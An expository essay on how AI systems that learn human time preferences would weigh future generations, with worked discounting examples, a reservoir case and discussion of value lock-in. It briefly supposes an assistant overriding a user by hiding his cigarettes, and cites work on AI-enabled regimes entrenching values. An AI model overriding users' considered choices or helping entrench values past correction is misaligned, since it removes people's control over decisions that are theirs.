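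The default is much harder to predict for a quick choice between two offers. It may depend on which offer she mentions first, whether the assistant reasons before answering, and which version of the model she is using.

Designers could probably replace this default. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched those levels closely. They didn't try this with time preferences, but the method might work for those too. Designers would still have to decide whether to train in one discount rate for everyone or have the assistant ask each user for their own.

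## What each choice implies for future generations

An assistant that has learned one person's discount rate may also apply it to decisions that affect people centuries from now. The weight it gives those people will depend on which discount curve its designers fitted and whether and how they corrected it.

Suppose a man would take $100 now over $110 in a year, but would take $110 in eleven years over $100 in ten. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.25 a year fits both choices. Next year's $110 is worth 110/1.25 = $88 to him today, so he takes the $100. The $100 in ten years is worth 100/3.5 = $28.57 to him today and the $110 in eleven years is worth 110/3.75 = $29.33, so he would wait for the $110.

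Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.98 fits them too. Under this model, next year's $110 is worth $86.24 today, and the two later payments are worth $65.37 and $70.46.

The two formulas give next year almost the same weight, but their weights for someone living 500 years from now differ by a factor of about 240. The table compares them with three ways of correcting the man's impatience.

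| What the system does | Weight after 1 year | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the hyperbola | 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.0079 |
| Keeps β and δ | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.000033 |
| Removes β and keeps δ | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.000041 |
| Fits an exponential to his one-year choice | 0.8 | 2 × 10^−10 | 3.5 × 10^−49 |
| Removes all discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Different ways to correct a discount function

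Removing present bias multiplies every future weight by the same factor, here 1/0.8 = 1.25. That helps the man with next year's savings. It raises the weight on someone living 500 years from now from 33 millionths to 41 millionths, which would hardly ever change a decision.

Removing β can still help distant people by preventing delay. Suppose the man runs a town that has agreed to seal a leaking waste store, which would cost $100,000 this year or $110,000 next year. If β and δ are both kept, next year's cost feels like $86,240, so he puts the work off, and he will face the same choice a year later. If β is removed, next year's cost counts as $107,800, so he does the work now. This protects the people whom the leak would have poisoned in 2500, even though removing β barely changes the weight given to their interests.

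A designer might instead treat the inconsistency as a fault and try to correct the man's short-sightedness by replacing the hyperbola with exponential discounting at 2 per cent a year. This gives the rest of his life more weight, with next year's rising from 0.8 to 0.98. But the hyperbolic discount rate declines with distance while the exponential rate stays constant, so people more than about 190 years away get less weight than they did under the hyperbola. Someone 500 years away gets about a two-hundredth as much.

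Hyperbolic discounting may not need correcting. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, show that it can be rational for people who are uncertain about their future discount rates. They point out that it gives the far future much more weight than exponential discounting does, which matters for environmental policy.

The hyperbola, though, gives any permanent flow of benefits an infinite value, however small the flow, as Masoliver (2018) notes. With the man's k, the total value of 1 unit every year, starting next year, grows without limit but very slowly. It takes more than 900,000 years to pass 49 units, the value of the same flow at a steady δ of 0.98. A man's choice about $110 should not determine how benefits are valued over such a long period.

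The weight given to people in the distant future changes substantially only if designers also remove steady discounting or add concern for other people as a separate term. For example, a designer could keep the man's δ for his own life but set a minimum weight of, say, 1/500 for every future person. Someone living 500 years from now would then count about fifty times as much as they do when only β is removed. The extra weight comes from a moral judgement about other people, which the man's choices about money neither support nor contradict.

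Every figure in the table beyond the first few decades is an extrapolation. The experiments behind these formulas test delays of months or years, and rewards that participants will receive themselves. Small differences in such data become enormous over centuries. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average discount rate in experiments at about 33 per cent a year, whereas macroeconomic models usually assume about 5 per cent. The lower rate gives people living 100 years from now more than ten billion times the weight that the higher one does.

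### People who leave no data

Someone born in 2226 can't take part in a study of time preferences today, buy anything, vote or rate a chatbot's answers. A system that learns only from behaviour therefore has no evidence of what this person wants, and will give weight to their interests only to the extent that living people care about them.

More data from living people wouldn't solve this. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) distinguishes whose values a system should include, which he calls standing, from how to measure those values. He argues that designers have to settle standing at the start and can't leave it to the AI, because any procedure the AI used to settle it would already include some people and exclude others. Women, for example, could get the vote only after men had voted on it. Similarly, a system that asks only living people whether the unborn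 should count has already excluded the unborn from that decision.

Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers. Passengers notice the time they save by going fast, but most of the harm from the extra energy use falls on other people, some of them not yet born. A study Baum cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed, which would be a large amount of energy across all the world's cars.

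Markets also leave out future people. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, imagines them bargaining with people alive today. They might offer to take on some of our debts if we polluted less, and we might accept. Both sides could gain, but the bargain can't take place, so today's prices and interest rates don't reflect what future people would have paid. A system that infers society's patience from interest rates therefore leaves out future people's preferences.

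In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt observe that future people, unlike most other groups, can't advocate for themselves. Current work on AI alignment does little to represent them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the task as finding fair ways to combine the diverse values "people actually hold", which leaves out people who don't exist yet and so hold no values.

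The usual remedy is a proxy, a living person who speaks for future people as a trustee speaks for a child. Baum thinks this may be the only way to represent them, but designers would still have to choose the proxies and decide how to measure their views. A proxy can be fairly confident that people in 2226 will want clean water, but much less confident about what they would think about sharing resources with people in 2426. Even a system with good proxies would therefore have to get its discount rate from somewhere else.

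### When love for descendants cancels out

*The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (Eden, 2024) shows that, under fairly broad conditions, adding living people's concern for their children and grandchildren to everyone's welfare makes almost no difference to how society should trade one generation's consumption against another's. Under those conditions, a system that measured this concern and counted it as welfare would give future generations little extra protection.

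Suppose parents give their children's well-being half as much weight as their own, and a planner adds up both generations' satisfaction equally. If the planner counts only these two generations, the parents' consumption has a weight of 1 and the children's has a weight of 1.5, because the children enjoy it and their parents also value it at half weight. If the planner also includes the concern that the grandparents had for the parents, and it was just as strong, the parents' consumption has a weight of 1.5 too.

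The same thing happens if the planner discounts each generation relative to the one before. Let b be the weight parents give their children's well-being, and ρ the planner's discount rate per generation. The total weights are then

parents: 1 + b(1 + ρ)

children: b + 1/(1 + ρ) = [1 + b(1 + ρ)]/(1 + ρ).

The children's weight divided by the parents' is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the planner's own discount rate. This ratio does not depend on b, the strength of family love.

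Eden's result holds only under several conditions. Both satisfaction and social welfare must be sums, so that one generation's consumption doesn't change how much another's matters. The population must grow or shrink at a steady rate, unless parents care equally about each child however many they have. The planner also must not discount later generations too steeply. If b(1 + ρ) is above 1, the concern of distant ancestors dominates the sum, and the relative weights of generations far from the first humans depend only on b.

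Real populations haven't grown steadily, so Eden tested the result with historical figures and United Nations projections. She set b at 0.067, based mainly on how many children people have and what children cost. If the planner doesn't discount later generations, ignoring altruism makes the discount rate wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points a year. Over 200 years, that changes a person's weight by only about 2 per cent. If the planner discounts later generations by 10 per cent a year, the error is at most 0.15 percentage points a year.

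With that value of b, the condition on discounting fails if the planner's rate exceeds about 11 per cent a year. This could easily happen if designers took the rate from experiments. The exponential fitted to the man's one-year choice has a discount rate of 25 per cent a year, which is too high for Eden's result to hold.

People are most likely to dispute the condition that the wishes of dead generations still count. Eden argues that a planner who could make binding promises would have promised the grandparents to look after their descendants, and should now act as if they had made that promise. Someone who thinks welfare consists only of experiences and sees no value in honouring the wishes of the dead can reject this. Without this condition, altruism makes more difference in the short run. With no other discounting, it raises the weight of people 25 or 100 years away by roughly 7 per cent,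 but it still has almost no effect on long-run discount rates.

So designers who give future generations weight in their own right don't need to measure how much people love their grandchildren to choose between generations. They might still need to if the choice affects how many people are born, which Eden's result doesn't cover. But if they count only the satisfaction of people alive now, altruism doesn't cancel out, and future people matter only as much as the living care about them. With b at 0.067 per generation, the living would give each descendant eight generations (about 200 years) away a weight of less than one in a billion.

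Concern for descendants can also look like present bias. In *Intergenerational Pure Altruism*, Galperti and Strulovici model people who care directly about the overall well-being of every later generation, including each generation's concern for its own descendants. Suppose a woman gives her child's overall well-being a weight of 0.4, her grandchild's 0.2 and her great-grandchild's 0.1, and each descendant feels the same way about the generations that follow. The grandchild's consumption matters to her both directly and through her child, so its total weight is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36. The total weight for the great-grandchild's consumption is 0.324.

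Her weights are 1, 0.4, 0.36 and 0.324, which drop sharply once and then fall by 10 per cent per generation. This is exactly the quasi-hyperbolic pattern, with a δ of 0.9 and a β of about 0.44, but she has neither given in to temptation nor broken a plan. A system that set β to 1 would more than double the weight of all her descendants. They might deserve the extra weight, but the system would be changing her values rather than correcting a bias.

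Treating generations equally while letting each person discount their own old age can create a different problem. Eden (2023) shows that these two choices conflict with equality between age groups. If everyone has a δ of 0.98 for their own life, a year at eighty matters to them about 30 per cent as much as a year at twenty. A planner who adds up lives valued this way would take resources from today's eighty-year-olds and give them to today's twenty-year-olds. To avoid this, the planner must either discount later generations at the rate people use for their own futures or disregard people's discounting of their own old age.

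### Using up a resource or keeping it

Suppose a region can either pump out an underground reservoir now, giving each of its million residents 1 unit of well-being, or keep the water for 200 years, when the population will be three million. Water will be scarcer by then, so each person would benefit as much from a smaller share. If the value of using the water now is 1, these are the values of keeping it.

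| Weights taken from | Weight of a person in 200 years | Value of keeping the water | People it must help later for each person now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hyperbola | 0.020 | 0.059 | 51 |
| β and δ | 0.014 | 0.042 | 71 |
| δ alone | 0.018 | 0.053 | 57 |
| No discounting | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A system that corrects present bias and then applies the man's δ to everyone will pump the water out. Removing β would change the decision only if the later population were between 57 and 71 times as large as today's. The argument for the correction was that present bias defeats people's own plans. That argument doesn't justify applying his δ to strangers, so designers who accept it still need another source for the weights given to future generations.

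Respecting people's impatience also leads to pumping if the system infers that impatience from their private choices. If it uses what they say about other people's lives, the result depends on the survey. Respondents in Cropper and colleagues' study valued one life now the same as 44 lives in 100 years, which again favours pumping. Law and colleagues' survey answers imply a weight of about 0.73 after 100 years and 0.57 after 1,000, so keeping the water would be worth at least 1.7. A system meant to respect residents' preferences would first have to choose which of these preferences to treat as theirs.

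If a system relies on considered judgement, nobody has to name a discount rate. Residents only have to decide, after thinking about it, whether they would give a person living in 200 years at least a third of the weight of a person living now. They may find that easier than answering a question about percentages per year. The system should describe to them both the drought in 2226 and what people today would go without.

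A system that gives everyone equal weight will keep the water, since 3 is greater than 1, unless the later benefit is too likely to be lost. Growiec and Prettner point out that the risk of human extinction is a reason to discount even for someone with no pure time preference. At Stern's extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, there is an 82 per cent chance that people will still be alive to drink the water, so keeping it is worth about 2.5. If the risk were above roughly 0.55 per cent a year, using the water now would be better.

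Growiec and Prettner find this troubling because it means that the more seriously people take extinction risk, the less reason they have to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. But a planner managing the reservoir still has to count the risk, because water kept for people who never live is wasted.

A planner might care about total well-being or, as Growiec and Prettner note, about average well-being in each period. On the average view, the reservoir does as much good for one million people as for three million, so the options are tied before accounting for risk. The larger population is a reason to keep the water only if designers have also decided to sum well-being across people.

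### Respecting a bias and correcting a value

Designers can go wrong by leaving a bias in place or by removing something that people value. When the decision concerns only one person's life, that person is harmed by either mistake. If an assistant treats a smoker's lapses as his preference, he gets ill. If it treats his enjoyment of smoking as a lapse when he has thought it over and wants to continue, it nags him or hides his cigarettes. He will at least notice the second mistake and complain, while the first may take decades to show.

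With the reservoir, the two possible mistakes harm different people. If residents neglect the future only because they haven't thought about it, and the system respects that neglect, people in 2226 go thirsty and can do nothing about it. If residents have thought carefully and do value their own lives more, and the system overrides them, today's residents are harmed instead. They can protest, sue, or vote for someone who will switch the system off, so a designer who worries mainly about complaints will lean towards pumping.

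The errors also differ in how easily people can undo them. If the region keeps the water and later regrets it, it can start pumping the next day, but it can't get back water it has already used. This is a good reason to wait when the system is unsure, but some of today's residents will die before anyone changes the policy, without getting their share. And if every generation waits in case the next one needs the water more, nobody will ever use it.

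How much value is lost by waiting depends on the discount function in dispute. Delaying the benefit by ten years reduces its value by 18 per cent under δ alone, but by 71 per cent under the man's hyperbola. So people who think the system should respect his hyperbola won't see a ten-year pause as a neutral compromise.

Mistakenly correcting a value can also harm future generations. If the hyperbola expressed what people valued, replacing it with a 2 per cent exponential would harm everyone more than 190 years away. In the woman's case, however, removing β would help her descendants. Designers can't tell whom a mistaken correction would harm until they specify the exact change.

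A wrong discount rate could do far more damage if it governed a whole civilisation. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on what could make the long-run future much worse than it might have been, lists such an error among the possible moral catastrophes. In its example, people in 2100 can make the next year better by some amount, but doing so makes every year for a million years from 2250 worse by half that amount. Someone who discounts by 2 per cent a year would narrowly refuse, contrary to the essay's claim, because the discounted losses add up to about 1.2 times the gain. If the losses started in 2270 instead, they would add up to only 0.8 times the gain, and the same person would accept. Without discounting, the losses are about half a million times the gain.

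### Fixing the estimate for good

A system that may have the wrong discount rate can keep several estimates or settle on one, and the choice matters more the further ahead the system looks. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) builds on Martin Weitzman's proof that if you are unsure which exponential rate is right and average the discount weights that the possible rates produce, the far future is discounted at the lowest of those rates.

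Suppose a system assigns equal probability to discount rates of 1, 2 and 3 per cent. Using only the middle rate gives a person 500 years away a weight of 0.000045, while averaging the weights from all three rates gives 0.0023, fifty times as much. More than 99 per cent of that average comes from the 1 per cent rate, because the weights from the other two are almost zero. The same calculation applies to a population in which a third of people hold each rate, so the most patient third would effectively decide how much the distant future counts.

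Uncertainty about k matters much less than uncertainty about which formula is right. Anchugina and colleagues prove that if all the candidates are hyperbolas, the far future is discounted as if k were the harmonic mean of its possible values. For values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, that is about 0.0164, which gives distant people only about a fifth more weight than the ordinary average of 0.02 would. If a system instead gave equal credence to the two curves that fit the man's choices, it would give people 500 years away a weight of 0.004, nearly all of it from the hyperbola.

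Designers would have to defend the choice to average. Averaging makes good sense if the uncertainty is about a fact, such as the yearly risk of extinction. It is more controversial if the uncertainty is about what people value or what is right, because the most patient view then dominates in the long run, however few people hold it.

A system with a permanent estimate might also attach the weights to calendar dates. Suppose it records the man's hyperbola in 2026 and never restarts it. The recorded weights are 1/26 for 2126 and 1/51 for 2226, so in 2126 the system will give a benefit in 2226 about half the weight of a benefit in 2126. A system that restarted the hyperbola each year would give the benefit in 2226 only 1/26 of the current year's weight. Fixing the weights would therefore protect people in 2226 from the impatience of people in 2126, but it would also hold people in 2126 to a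 ranking they never agreed to, inferred from the man's answer to a question about $110.

Several writers think AI could make such arrangements last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime would find it much easier to ensure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones, so its values could persist for an extremely long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, people alive now and the systems they build will make many of the choices that determine how well things go for later generations.

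Regular updates may not be enough to prevent this. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses simulations to show how false beliefs can become entrenched when people learn from language models that are themselves learning from people. It also finds some evidence in real chatbot conversations that the variety of ideas falls after developers release new versions of a model. Attitudes to the future could become entrenched in the same way. If people in 2126 have grown up with advice from a system that gives almost no weight to the twenty-third century, a new survey may just reproduce the discount rate they learned from that system.
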